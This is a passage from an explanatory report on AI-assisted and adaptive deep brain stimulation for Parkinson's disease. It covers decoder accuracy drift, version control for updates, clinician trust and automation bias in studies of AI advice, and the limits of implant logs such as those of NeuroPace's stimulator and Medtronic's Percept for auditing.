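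The team may well have recorded some of this elsewhere, since the study had ethical review and the paper is mainly about engineering. A clinic would need all of it, especially if nobody is in the room with the patient. *In-Home Video and IMU Kinematics of Self Guided Tasks* describes a prototype home platform that can update adaptive DBS algorithms remotely.

An earlier UCSF study shows why someone should review the choice of signal. In *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2023) asked three patients which symptom bothered them most and found the amplitudes each needed when under- and overtreated. Software then searched for a brain signal that tracked the symptom. In all three patients, it selected a narrow 65–70 Hz rhythm that is strong when the patient is moving too much, so the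 controllers lowered the current when the rhythm was strong. In a blinded comparison at home, with about a month on each treatment, all three spent less time with their most bothersome symptom on adaptive stimulation than on conventional stimulation.

However, the rhythm weakens during sleep, so the controllers spent 96% of the night at the higher amplitude, although a sleeping patient may need less stimulation. Oehrn and colleagues note that a beta signal would probably have had the opposite effect. A clinician who saw only the daytime results could approve the rhythm as a control signal without realising that it also determined the dose at night.

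### Two studies of walking

Two studies published in *Nature Medicine* on 15 June 2026 used similar methods to help people with Parkinson's disease walk.

*Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease* (Louie, Balakid and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller, used with five patients at UCSF, that changes the current within each step, as the leg swings forward. A computer searched every recording site and every frequency range between 2.5 and 50 Hz for the best signal for each side of the brain, and the researchers then refined the control settings by hand. The amplitude ranged from 50% to 100% of the value the clinicians had already chosen for continuous stimulation, so the controller could not exceed a dose the patient already received.

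All five patients tried it at the clinic, where they had 12–15 minutes to get used to it and then walked 250 steps. Three went on to a double-blind test at home, with 8–10 days on each of three settings: continuous stimulation, more current during the leg swing, and less current during the swing.

The odds of a patient reporting fewer falls on a given day were about four times as high with more current during the swing as with continuous stimulation. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 20.22, so the true effect could be very small. The result comes from two people, because the third patient never fell on any setting. Freezing episodes did not decrease overall and became more frequent in one patient. Stiffness ratings were worse on both adaptive settings, mainly because of the patient who never fell.

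Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) recorded brain signals from 35 people in Switzerland but tested adaptive stimulation in only four (*Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*). The test consisted of one session to check eligibility and two full-day sessions. The Stimulating Brains podcast episode *Making DBS Respond to Everyday Movement* describes this as "brief, supervised testing" and notes that some participants benefited from more stimulation during walking and others from less.

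In this system, the trained model runs on an outside computer and never controls the current. It learns to tell sitting, standing and walking apart and suggests the most informative frequency band. The researchers try the suggestion on the patient, refine it and enter one band for each side, and the implant applies a threshold. The implant can therefore distinguish only sitting from walking, but whoever approves the setting has one band and one threshold to check, rather than a set of weights.

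### How a decoder loses accuracy

The Swiss recordings also show that a decoder can fail within hours. Scafa and colleagues trained decoders on patients who were off both medication and stimulation. The decoders scored 66.5% on a measure that counts both missed activities and false alarms. When the same patients received their usual medication and stimulation, the score dropped to 38.2%, not far above guessing among three activities. Decoders trained on patients under treatment scored 63.4% in a somewhat easier test, but a single decoder trained on both conditions could not handle them accurately. A change of prescription could therefore make an approved decoder unreliable without any change to the implant.

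The signal can also shift over longer periods. Louie and colleagues compared the strength of their chosen signals before and after clinicians optimised stimulation, and during adaptive stimulation. They describe the signals as stable, but 5 of the 19 comparisons showed a large shift. As with BrainSense, such a shift could leave a threshold out of date.

Souei and colleagues found that only 6 of 73 studies of adaptive stimulation tested performance over time. In one, the accuracy of a sleep classifier fell from 92% to 76% across nights. Over an eight-hour night, it would be wrong for about 115 minutes instead of 38. In another, a tremor predictor that had caught every episode caught between 50% and 100% of them in sessions at least a week apart. Performance held up better on simpler tasks. One program told sleep from waking with 85–93% accuracy over five to seven nights.

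These figures measure the decoders' accuracy, not its effect on patients. A less accurate decoder may do little harm if the patient is comfortable at every amplitude it can set. But the figures show that a decoder's accuracy on the day of approval is a poor guide to its accuracy over the following month.

### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning would make approval harder still. A controller of this kind tries an action, receives a score for the result and changes its own rule to raise its score. In DBS, this work is still done in simulation. Souei and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such a controller stimulated two brain targets in simulations of Parkinson's disease. It suppressed tremor about 80% better than controllers that stimulated one target.

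A simulation can't show whether a real patient would tolerate the poor settings that a controller tries while it learns. It's also unclear what a clinician would be approving if the controller kept learning inside the implant, since its rule might change the same day it was approved. The clinic could stop the learning and approve a fixed version, or it could approve only the limits within which the controller may experiment. The second option would require much more confidence in the limits.

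### What a new version needs

Souei and colleagues call for version records and documented update policies. The threshold repair on day 384 of the UCSF study is a good test case for both because it changed only one number in the decoder.

Even this small repair changes when the current rises, so the repaired controller should have its own version number. The number should identify the complete set of bands, weights, thresholds and timings used on each side of the brain. Otherwise, someone comparing sessions before and after the repair could not tell which controller produced which result.

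The new version also needs to be tested on recordings made after both the training data and the change that prompted the update. These should include recordings of the patient on and off medication and at each amplitude the controller can use. Running the old version on the same recordings would show whether the update helps.

The two kinds of error need separate pass marks, set before anyone sees the results. Suppose a clinic required the higher amplitude for at least 80% of the time the hand was moving and no more than 20% of the time it was still. In Dixon and colleagues' simulation of the original decoders, the left side would pass, with 86% and 17%, but the right side would fail despite reaching 90% during movement, because it gave the higher amplitude for 31% of the time the hand was still.

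A new version should keep the same safety limits. If it needs a higher amplitude or a faster rise in current, the clinician should decide that separately, with the patient present. The UCSF study shows that good limits can keep a decoder's errors tolerable. Its inverted stimulation behaved like a decoder that was wrong whenever the real one was right. The patient's right hand slowed down and the patient rated the treatment worse, but could tolerate it because the researchers had chosen the amplitudes with this in mind. Before installing any decoder, a clinic could run a similar check by asking the patient to move at the lower amplitude and rest at the higher one, though this would not reveal effects that take days to appear.

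A named person has to approve the change. An engineer can confirm that the decoder passed its test but not that the patient is better off, so the treating clinician should review the test results and make the final decision. A regulator may authorise some software changes in advance, but that does not show that a change suits a particular patient. For small repairs, the clinician could approve a rule instead of each change. Dixon and colleagues suggest that future systems could rescale the signal automatically. A clinician might, for example, allow the threshold to move by up to 10%, provided that the system records every change and holds larger ones for approval.

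Finally, an update must be reversible. Keeping the previous version protects the patient if the update is faulty, but it helps less if the brain signal has changed, because that change may have stopped the old version from working. The patient therefore also needs a fallback setting that stimulates continuously, which the clinician should recheck whenever medication or symptoms change.

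## How clinicians decide whether to accept a recommendation

Clinicians who approve a setting or a new controller can rarely check the calculation behind it, so they have to judge it on some other basis. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) asked 20 clinicians who work with closed-loop devices what they would want to know.

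### What the 20 clinicians asked for

Between August 2024 and January 2025, the researchers interviewed 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists, 16 of them in Germany and four in Switzerland. They found the participants through publications, hospital websites, a German register of DBS centres and referrals from other participants. The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average and covered the algorithm, its training data, its output and the design of the screen. After six interviews, the researchers added a question about the trade-off between information on the algorithm and hands-on familiarity with the device.

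Nine of the 20 saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or its number of layers. Six accepted that AI models are opaque and were willing to use them anyway. Some compared the models to conventional DBS, which helps patients although nobody fully understands how it works.

Four clinicians doubted that training data could cover the full range of symptoms, and wanted to know whether the patients in it resembled their own. Three wanted access to the raw recordings, and three worried about noise and artifacts. Four thought brain signals alone were not enough and wanted the program to also use wearable sensors, video or patients' own reports.

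The output was participants' main concern (11 of 20). Seven wanted firm safety limits, especially for situations such as driving. Participants also wanted realistic trials showing that patients benefit, and three called the field overhyped.

These numbers show how many people raised each point, so a clinician who never mentioned safety limits may still want them. The participants were also an unusual group, as all had published in the field, nine were professors and 18 were men. A neurologist who programs a few stimulators a year might want different information.

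Schopp and colleagues recommend explanation methods such as SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a result. The interviews provide little support for this, because only three participants mentioned such formal methods unprompted.

### Gut feeling as a test

The clinicians were more inclined to trust a recommendation that matched their own reasoning or "gut feeling". The paper doesn't report how many of them felt this way.

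One participant described a research project in which an algorithm picked out a hormone level as an important predictor. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level merely identified very sick patients who were taking a particular drug.

Clinicians probably have weaker intuitions about brain signals than about stimulation settings. Schopp and colleagues point out that few clinicians learn to read recordings of these signals. A neurologist may sense that 4.5 mA is too much for a patient but have no intuition about whether a 65–70 Hz rhythm is a good control signal.

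Settings recommended by software have a mixed record. The Illumina 3D software spread the current over nearly all the contacts, which Umemura and colleagues say clinicians rarely do in routine programming. Nearly all their patients went back to the expert setting, so a clinician would have been right to doubt the software's. In the open-label C-SURF study of dystonia, the program often chose a different contact from the clinicians, which a clinician who insisted on familiar contacts would have rejected, but symptoms fell at least as much as they did with the clinicians' settings.

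Suppose a clinician applies the test strictly when choosing between two contacts, one of which is better. Suppose also that, working separately, the clinician would pick the better contact in 80 of 100 patients and the program would pick it in 90.

| Out of 100 patients | Their mistakes are unrelated | The clinician shares all the program's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
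| Only the program right | 18 | 10 |
| Only the clinician right | 8 | 0 |

If the clinician rejects every recommendation that differs from their own choice, 80 patients get the better contact whether or not the clinician and the program share mistakes, the same number as without the program. The clinician gains only confidence in the choices that match the program's. That confidence is reasonable when their mistakes are unrelated, because both are then wrong in only 2 of the 74 patients on whom they agree. When they share mistakes, both are wrong in 10 of the 90 patients on whom they agree, and nobody has a reason to check those choices again.

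In DBS, the software and the clinician are quite likely to make the same mistakes. StimFit was trained on ratings that clinicians made during monopolar reviews, and a clinician's impression often comes from the same kind of quick test, so both could miss a side effect that takes hours to appear. A disagreement means less than the example suggests, because quite different settings can work about equally well in practice.

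Doctors in other specialties seem to turn down good advice when it contradicts their own judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, the pathologists were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Automation bias in its purest form occurred in only about 7% of cases. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes considered AI support useful especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but the support had little effect on their performance.

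A clinician's gut feeling is more useful for deciding how carefully to test a recommended setting than for deciding whether to accept it. An unusual recommendation warrants a closer look at its inputs and a longer trial on the patient, but a familiar one still needs the usual check.

### The NeuroXplain screen

*Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) draws on the interviews to propose a design called NeuroXplain, which would add a dashboard to Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a research implant system. The dashboard would show the clinician recent brain recordings, the patient's activity, any wearable sensor data and the current settings. Beside each recommendation, it would show the supporting evidence, the expected benefit and the possible side effects. Recommendations would take effect only if a clinician approved them at a routine appointment.

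The screen below is an invented example based on that description. The limits and the three choices at the bottom fill in details that the paper leaves open.

| Part of the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Current setting | Left side, 2.4 mA, 130 Hz, 60 microseconds |
| Proposed setting | Left side, 2.8 mA, nothing else changed |
| Reason | Beta power was high on 9 of the last 14 afternoons, and the patient's watch recorded slower movement at the same times |
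| Expected effect | 4 points better on the MDS-UPDRS-III, with a plausible range from 1 point worse to 9 points better |
| Limits | The clinician's maximum is 3.2 mA; speech slurred at 3.5 mA in the last review |
| Supporting evidence | Links to published studies and results from similar patients |
| Decision | Accept and test, change, or reject, with a reason |

The stated reason is useful because the clinician can check it. If the patient has been taking the lunchtime pill late, taking it earlier may be a better remedy than increasing the current. The range is also useful because it shows that this patient might not improve at all.

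The paper reports no test of NeuroXplain with clinicians, and its sample screen uses dummy data. Nobody has shown that the dashboard helps clinicians reject bad settings or accept good ones.

The design's feedback process could worsen mistakes that the clinician and the program share. When the two agree, the software would automatically label the case "matched". When they disagree, the clinician would choose from a set of responses. Clinicians could also label recommendations "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and developers would use this feedback to retrain the program. Because the feedback records the clinician's opinion and not the patient's outcome, the program could become better at predicting that opinion without becoming better at treating patients. Also training the program on the patient's condition at the next visit would reduce this problem.

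### When the advice is wrong

No published experiment appears to have given DBS clinicians deliberately bad settings to see whether they noticed. The experiments described here all come from other specialties, so their error rates may not apply to DBS.

The nearest equivalent is a study of drug dosing in intensive care, where, as in deep brain stimulation, there is no single right answer. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 doctors treat simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor examined a mannequin, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw a recommendation on a screen. The researchers wrote the recommendations and showed every doctor four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which proposed an extreme over- or underdose.

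The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop a recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 92% including those for which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. About 6 would have gone through without either safeguard. More of the doctors would probably have missed a subtler error.

The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 5 in every 100 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 4 unsafe ones and 28 safe ones at these rates. Some of those 28 decisions might be sensible, because a safe dose isn't necessarily the best dose. But a clinic that saw only the total of 32 could not tell whether its program was dangerous or its doctors were too suspicious.

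The screen gave four kinds of explanation, including the data that had most influenced the recommendation. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but not significantly more at the explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised an unsafe dose from the dose itself.

### Whether explanations help

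Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The ranges in the table cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

| Form of advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
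|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without AI and 7.2 points ahead of those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors catch errors. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with a list of five possible diagnoses, but not when it is compared with a diagnosis alone, because radiologists in those two groups followed wrong advice about equally rarely. Compared with a diagnosis alone, reasoning mainly led radiologists to accept more correct advice. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases versus 75%), but the advantage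 remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

A DBS program that offers several settings could cause the same problem as the list of five. The clinician might compare the options on the screen and forget that all of them could be poor.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care doctors on 12 skin disease cases each, with a program that was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice did almost no harm, but the doctors' first diagnosis without AI was right in only 11.5% of cases, so they had little accuracy to lose. With AI, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, which means they passed over a lot of correct advice.

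Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. That is true on average, but the 8-point gap between a prediction alone and one with a language model's explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The explanations also had a benefit: they brought the doctors' confidence more into line with their accuracy.

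Xu and colleagues also found more deference when doctors saw a language model's explanation before making their own diagnosis. The proportion of "deferential" doctors rose by 19 percentage points, or about four people in groups of roughly 19. The label is also too broad, because it applies to any doctor who misdiagnosed every case the AI got wrong. With an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, about three-quarters of doctors would do that without deferring to the AI.

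Two other experiments found much more harm from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those who received correct suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Because both groups had taken the training, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

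*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors believed it came from a human expert. A senior colleague's mistaken stimulation setting may therefore be just as hard to challenge as a program's.

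Warning clinicians about individual recommendations may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT suggestions that contained errors in half the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, produced by three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A DBS clinic would need a similar check, such as a second program that makes different mistakes from the first, though both programs might still miss the same error.

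Explanations seem better at raising trust than at preventing harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies looked at safety. Two found that explanations improved it, two found that they worsened it, and two found mixed results or no effect. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) shows a similar imbalance. When a language model used tools and showed its steps, doctors distrusted a correct answer only 5 times, compared with 37 for a version without tools, but they still trusted an incorrect answer 49 times, compared with 67. Part of the difference may reflect how often each version was right.

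DBS clinicians should rely more on testing a recommendation on the patient than on the AI's explanation for it. Unlike radiologists, they can usually try the recommended change, watch the result and reverse it.

### Lost practice and wider access

That test requires skill, and clinicians who routinely press "accept" get less practice at it. The only direct evidence on loss of skill that Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop.

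Nobody seems to have measured whether clinicians lose DBS programming skills by relying on recommendations. The risk is plausible, because a clinician who stops doing monopolar reviews will still need to do them when a scan is poor or the program's setting fails. Trainees are a separate worry because, unlike the Polish doctors, who already had their skill, they may never acquire it if they train with a recommendation always on the screen.

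Some patients can't easily reach an expert. In *Accelerated symptom improvement in Parkinson’s disease via remote internet-based optimization*, a randomised trial, patients whose stimulators were programmed in person travelled an average of 102.5 km to the clinic. They spent an average of 15.2 hours having their settings adjusted, including travel and overnight stays, compared with 0.8 hours for patients in the remote group.

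Software might help by letting each clinician see more patients. Boston Scientific's section of the *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that image guidance cut programming time by 56–75%, with similar outcomes. Umemura and colleagues suggest that automated programming could support centres with little experience, even though it did worse than expert settings in their study. This is reasonable because patients at these centres may not have access to expert programming, but the idea needs to be tested in a trial that compares the software with what those centres do now.

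The software may not reach the places that need it most. In *Real-world deep brain stimulation programming practices for Parkinson's disease in India*, a survey of 50 clinicians, 22% said they had no access to tools for choosing contacts from brain signals. The survey could not include hospitals that have no DBS clinician.

Inexperienced clinicians would gain the most from good recommendations, but the mammography experiment suggests that bad ones would also mislead them most. The intensive-care study suggests that second opinions could help. Junior doctors asked for one in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, and stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations, compared with 91%. A small DBS centre could get similar protection by pairing the software with an expert available by video. With that support, the gain in access seems worth clinicians losing some practice.

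At a large centre, the balance is different because patients already have access to experts, and trainees and smaller hospitals depend on those experts' skill. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to their own judgement before seeing the AI's. A DBS clinician could test a few contacts and write down a preferred setting before opening the recommendation. This would give clinicians some practice and reveal disagreements with the AI, but it would take some of the time the software was meant to save. A centre might therefore do it for one patient in five, and for every patient a trainee programs.

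## What the logs record, and what an audit would need

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of what the software proposed, who decided what, what stimulation the patient received and what followed. It can start with a clinician's note of their preferred setting, written before they open the software's recommendation. Brain implants already keep logs automatically, but those logs cover only part of this record. NeuroPace's stimulator for epilepsy and Medtronic's Percept both have well-documented logs.

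### NeuroPace's epilepsy stimulator

The NeuroPace RNS System, which the FDA approved in 2013, sits in the skull and connects to leads in or on the brain. It analyses brain activity continuously. When the signal crosses a threshold that suggests a seizure is starting, the implant delivers a "therapy" of one or two bursts of stimulation.

Marks and colleagues describe several limits on the implant's stimulation. It delivers no more than five therapies in a row for one event. If it still detects seizure activity after the fifth, it stops stimulating until that detection ends and a new one begins. The clinician also sets a daily maximum. Patients can suspend stimulation by holding a magnet within an inch of the implant, unless the clinician has disabled this option, and stimulation resumes when they take the magnet away. When adaptive stimulation is paused on a Percept, by contrast, the patient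 still receives stimulation at a fixed amplitude.

The implant can store up to 32 minutes of brain recordings, 28 days of hourly event counts and one to two days of time-stamped events. Patients transfer the data to a monitor at home, and authorised clinicians can read it in a cloud database. Clinicians can also use the database to simulate how a new detection setting would have classified stored events before they program it.

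Sisterson, Wozny and colleagues (2020), in *A Rational Approach to Understanding and Evaluating Responsive Neurostimulation*, measured how complete these records were in 12 patients with an earlier model, which could hold only about four 90-second recordings at a time. The database had recordings for a mean of 3.0% of events (median 0.6%).

The list of time-stamped events was 72.9% complete on average. It could hold about 700 events between uploads, and once it was full, the implant did not add new ones. The average was 39.5 events an hour, or 948 a day, so a patient at that rate who uploaded data once a day would lose about a quarter of them. New recordings, however, replaced the oldest ones. After a day with many events, the database could therefore contain a recording of the latest event but no entry for it in the list.

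The surviving recordings were also a biased sample. Based on the recordings alone, the detectors caught 51.5% of seizure patterns and correctly ignored 93.2% of other activity. When Sisterson and colleagues weighted the recordings by the implant's more complete daily counts, the detectors caught 68.1% of seizure patterns and correctly ignored 84.6% of other activity. The size and direction of the error varied unpredictably, so a clinician relying on the recordings could change a detector that was working well or keep one that was working poorly.

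Some of the missing entries were for actions by patients or clinicians. A patient's use of the magnet could appear in a recording but not in the event list. A clinician's programming change could be missing from the database if the programming laptop had not uploaded it properly. Anyone reviewing overrides would need records of both the magnet use and the programming changes.

The newer model has twice the storage, but Sisterson and colleagues expected the biases to persist. Doubling four 90-second recordings gives only 12 minutes, so the 32 minutes that Marks and colleagues reported may refer to recordings from fewer channels.

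An auditor needs to know the implant's stimulation limits to interpret even a complete log. The patients reached their daily maximum on 5.6% of treatment days. If the log for such a day shows no stimulation in the evening, the patient may have had seizure activity that the implant could not treat because it had already reached the maximum.

### Medtronic's Percept

Swinnen, Buijink and colleagues (2025) give the best description of Percept's logs in *Pitfalls and practical suggestions for using local field potential recordings*. They drew on their own clinical and research experience with the implant and on Medtronic's manual. Medtronic was not involved in the work.

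At home, the implant keeps two kinds of record. The Timeline stores average beta power and average stimulation amplitude for each 10-minute period. The Events log stores a snapshot of brain activity when the patient presses a button to report an event such as a fall or a dose of medication.

Zhang, Sanger and colleagues (2025) report in *Rhythms in Longitudinal Thalamic Recordings are Linked to Seizure Risk* that the Timeline records 144 brain-signal values a day for each side of the brain. The Percept PC keeps 60 days of values and then overwrites the oldest, while the rechargeable Percept RC keeps 35 days. Zhang and colleagues scheduled their downloads about every 60 days, which leaves no margin for a late appointment.

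| | NeuroPace RNS System | Percept PC |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signal | Up to 32 minutes of recordings | 10-minute averages in one 5 Hz band, plus snapshots when the patient reports an event |
| Stimulation | Therapies listed with time-stamped events for one to two days | 10-minute average amplitude for 60 days |
| When the memory is full | New recordings replace the oldest; the earlier model left new events off its list | New averages replace the oldest |
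| Patient's own entries | Use of the magnet | Up to four types of event, with room for 400 snapshots |
| How clinicians get the data | Home monitor and cloud database | Tablet connected to the implant, with files for export |

Storing the raw signal all day would be impractical. According to *BrainSense differences between Percept PC and Percept RC*, a supplement to the paper by Swinnen and colleagues, one hour of live recording uses about a day of the Percept PC's battery life. At that rate, a full day of recording would use more than three weeks of battery life.

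The averages are detailed enough to reveal some faults. For example, if Stecher has a Percept PC and his amplitude was stuck at its minimum for weeks, the Timeline should show a nearly flat line, as long as someone downloaded it within 60 days.

The averages can hide shorter problems. Suppose the adaptive limits are 2.0 and 3.0 mA and the default dual-threshold ramps apply to the whole range. The amplitude could climb from 2.0 to 3.0 mA in 2.5 minutes, fall back over five minutes and stay at 2.0 mA for another 2.5. The Timeline would show a single value of about 2.4 mA. If a patient felt dizzy at 3.0 mA, the log would not show that the implant had reached that amplitude.

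For each entry in the Events log, the implant records for 30 seconds but stores only the strength of the signal at each frequency, not the raw signal. Swinnen and colleagues found that the exported event data did not include the stimulation amplitude. Medtronic's patient app saves settings with each event, but these may be the programmed settings rather than the amplitude at that moment. A clinician can estimate the amplitude from the Timeline if the data are less than 60 days old. The estimate is least reliable when the amplitude is changing, as it often is during adaptive stimulation.

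The implant's clock can drift by several minutes over weeks or months. When a clinician corrects it, the recorded times of past events change too, so the same event can appear at 12:11 in one file and 12:12 in the next. Exported files use Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven or eight hours ahead of California.

An event's timestamp records when the patient pressed the button, which may not be when the symptom occurred. In Oliveira, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), *DBScope as a versatile computational toolbox*, most of one patient's reports of feeling stuck came just after a report of taking medication. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that taking the pill may have reminded the patient to report earlier stiffness. A reviewer who took the timestamps literally might conclude that the medication made the patient worse.

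A change of treatment can also interrupt the recordings. In *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation*, a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, three of the 12 patients switched soon after starting DBS to a stimulation setup that did not allow sensing, so there were no brain recordings for part of their treatment.

### When the display is wrong

A complete log can still be wrong. Some patients receive stimulation that cycles on and off. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (March 2021) warned clinicians about an error that could occur when they copied cycling settings from an older implant to a new Percept PC. When the error occurred, the clinician's screen and reports showed that cycling was on, but it was off and the patient was receiving continuous stimulation.

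*Neural signal data collection and analysis of Percept PC BrainSense recordings* (Sanger, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes a common cycle for epilepsy of one minute on and five minutes off. Without cycling, a patient prescribed that schedule would receive six times as much stimulation. Medtronic's notice focused on the risk of the battery running down early. The company had received two complaints, and in one case surgeons had to remove the implant because its battery had run out too soon.

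Clinicians could see the error by streaming live data from the implant, because the graph showed stimulation that never stopped. Comparing the printed report with the on-screen settings would not have revealed it, as both were wrong. Medtronic's July follow-up, another *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021), announced corrected software that detected and cleared the invalid settings. The clinician then had to reprogram them.

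In another fault, the clinician's app could crash about a minute after connecting to a Percept PC because of how it read the implant's stored information, according to a separate *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) from Medtronic. Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic issues EU safety warning for Percept PC deep brain stimulation implant* (2021) reported that this could happen when the implant's data log was full. The implant kept delivering stimulation, but the clinician could change the settings only in one-minute sessions. Medtronic knew of three complaints and no harm to patients. Programming software should let a clinician change or stop stimulation even when it cannot read the log.

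### What a stimulation log leaves out

Suppose a Percept log shows that the average amplitude on the left side rose from 2.4 to 2.6 mA on 3 March. The clinician may have accepted a recommendation of 2.6 mA, reduced one of 2.8 mA, or rejected one of 2.2 mA and raised the amplitude instead. There may have been no recommendation, or the patient may have made the change with the handheld programmer. The stimulation is the same in every case. The clinic's notes might show which of these happened, but only if the clinician wrote it down.

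Software designed around a clinician's approval can have the same gap. In *AI-driven personalised management platform enhances glycaemic control and remission rates*, Amuti, Kadier and colleagues (2026) tested a program in China that wrote care plans for people with type 2 diabetes. The plans covered blood sugar targets, diet, exercise and how often to test. A physician had to approve each plan before the patient received it, and could edit it or accept it with one click. The program revised the plan at each later visit.

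Blood sugar improved more among the 655 patients who completed the study with these plans than among the 688 who received routine care. But the researchers did not track how often physicians accepted or rejected the plans, explaining that they had designed the system to fit smoothly into clinical work. The results therefore can't show whether the program wrote good plans or the physicians corrected bad ones, or whether the physicians read the plans before clicking.

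Convenience is a weak reason for not recording physicians' changes, since the program already had to register each approval before sending the plan. If it had also saved the draft and final versions, the researchers could have counted the changes later without asking physicians for another click. Only recording the reasons for the changes would have required extra work.

### A record of one recommendation

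The record below is invented and continues the example from the NeuroXplain screen, in which software proposed raising the left-side amplitude from 2.4 to 2.8 mA. The last column shows whether Percept's own logs and session files could supply each entry.

| Field | Example entry | In Percept's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 3 March 2026, 10:05 clinic time, 15:05 universal time; routine visit | Partly |
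| Inputs | Beta power and watch data from 17 February to 2 March, with watch data missing for one day; current medication list | Beta power only |
| Software | Recommendation program 4.2; clinician's app 5.0 | App only |
| Clinician's own choice, made first | 2.5 mA | No |
| Recommendation | 2.8 mA, nothing else changed; expected to improve the MDS-UPDRS-III by 4 points | No |
| Decision | Changed to 2.6 mA by Dr A at 10:50 | Only the new setting |
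| Reason | Speech became less clear after 20 minutes at 2.8 mA | No |
| Delivered setting | 2.6 mA, read back from the implant and checked on the live graph | Yes |
| Way back | Old program at 2.4 mA stored on the implant; patient shown how to select it | Program only |
| Outcome after two weeks | Telephone call: afternoons easier, speech normal, old program not used | No |
| Outcome after three months | MDS-UPDRS-III 2 points better, tested at the same time after medication as before | No |

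The clinician should set the follow-up dates when making the decision. If the clinic recorded outcomes only when patients came back with a problem, every setting would look worse than it was. A missed follow-up should stay in the record as missing, because patients who don't return may differ from those who do.

The software entry should identify every program that affected the result. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) lists separate version numbers for the clinician's app and the patient's app, and a recommendation program would add a third. An update to any of these programs could change what the clinician sees or what the patient can do.

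Adaptive stimulation needs a different record because no one decides each change in amplitude. The FDA lists ten main settings a clinician can configure, including the frequency band and the ramp times. The record should show the values of all ten before and after each clinic visit, with the reason for any change. It should also show when the patient paused the adaptation and for how long, since pausing is the patient's main way to override it.

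### Forty recommendations

A clinic can use records like these to count how often its clinicians override the software. In another invented example, a program makes one recommendation for each of 40 patients. Clinicians accept 28, change 8 and reject 4.

- Acceptance rate: 28 ÷ 40 = 70%
- Change rate: 8 ÷ 40 = 20%
- Rejection rate: 4 ÷ 40 = 10%
- Override rate: (8 + 4) ÷ 40 = 30%

The 70% does not measure the program's accuracy, and the 30% does not show that clinicians are keeping patients safe. Suppose that two clinics have identical rates, and that 4 of the 40 recommendations at each were unsafe.

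| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations accepted | 0 | 4 |
| Unsafe recommendations changed or rejected | 4 | 0 |
| Safe recommendations accepted | 28 | 24 |
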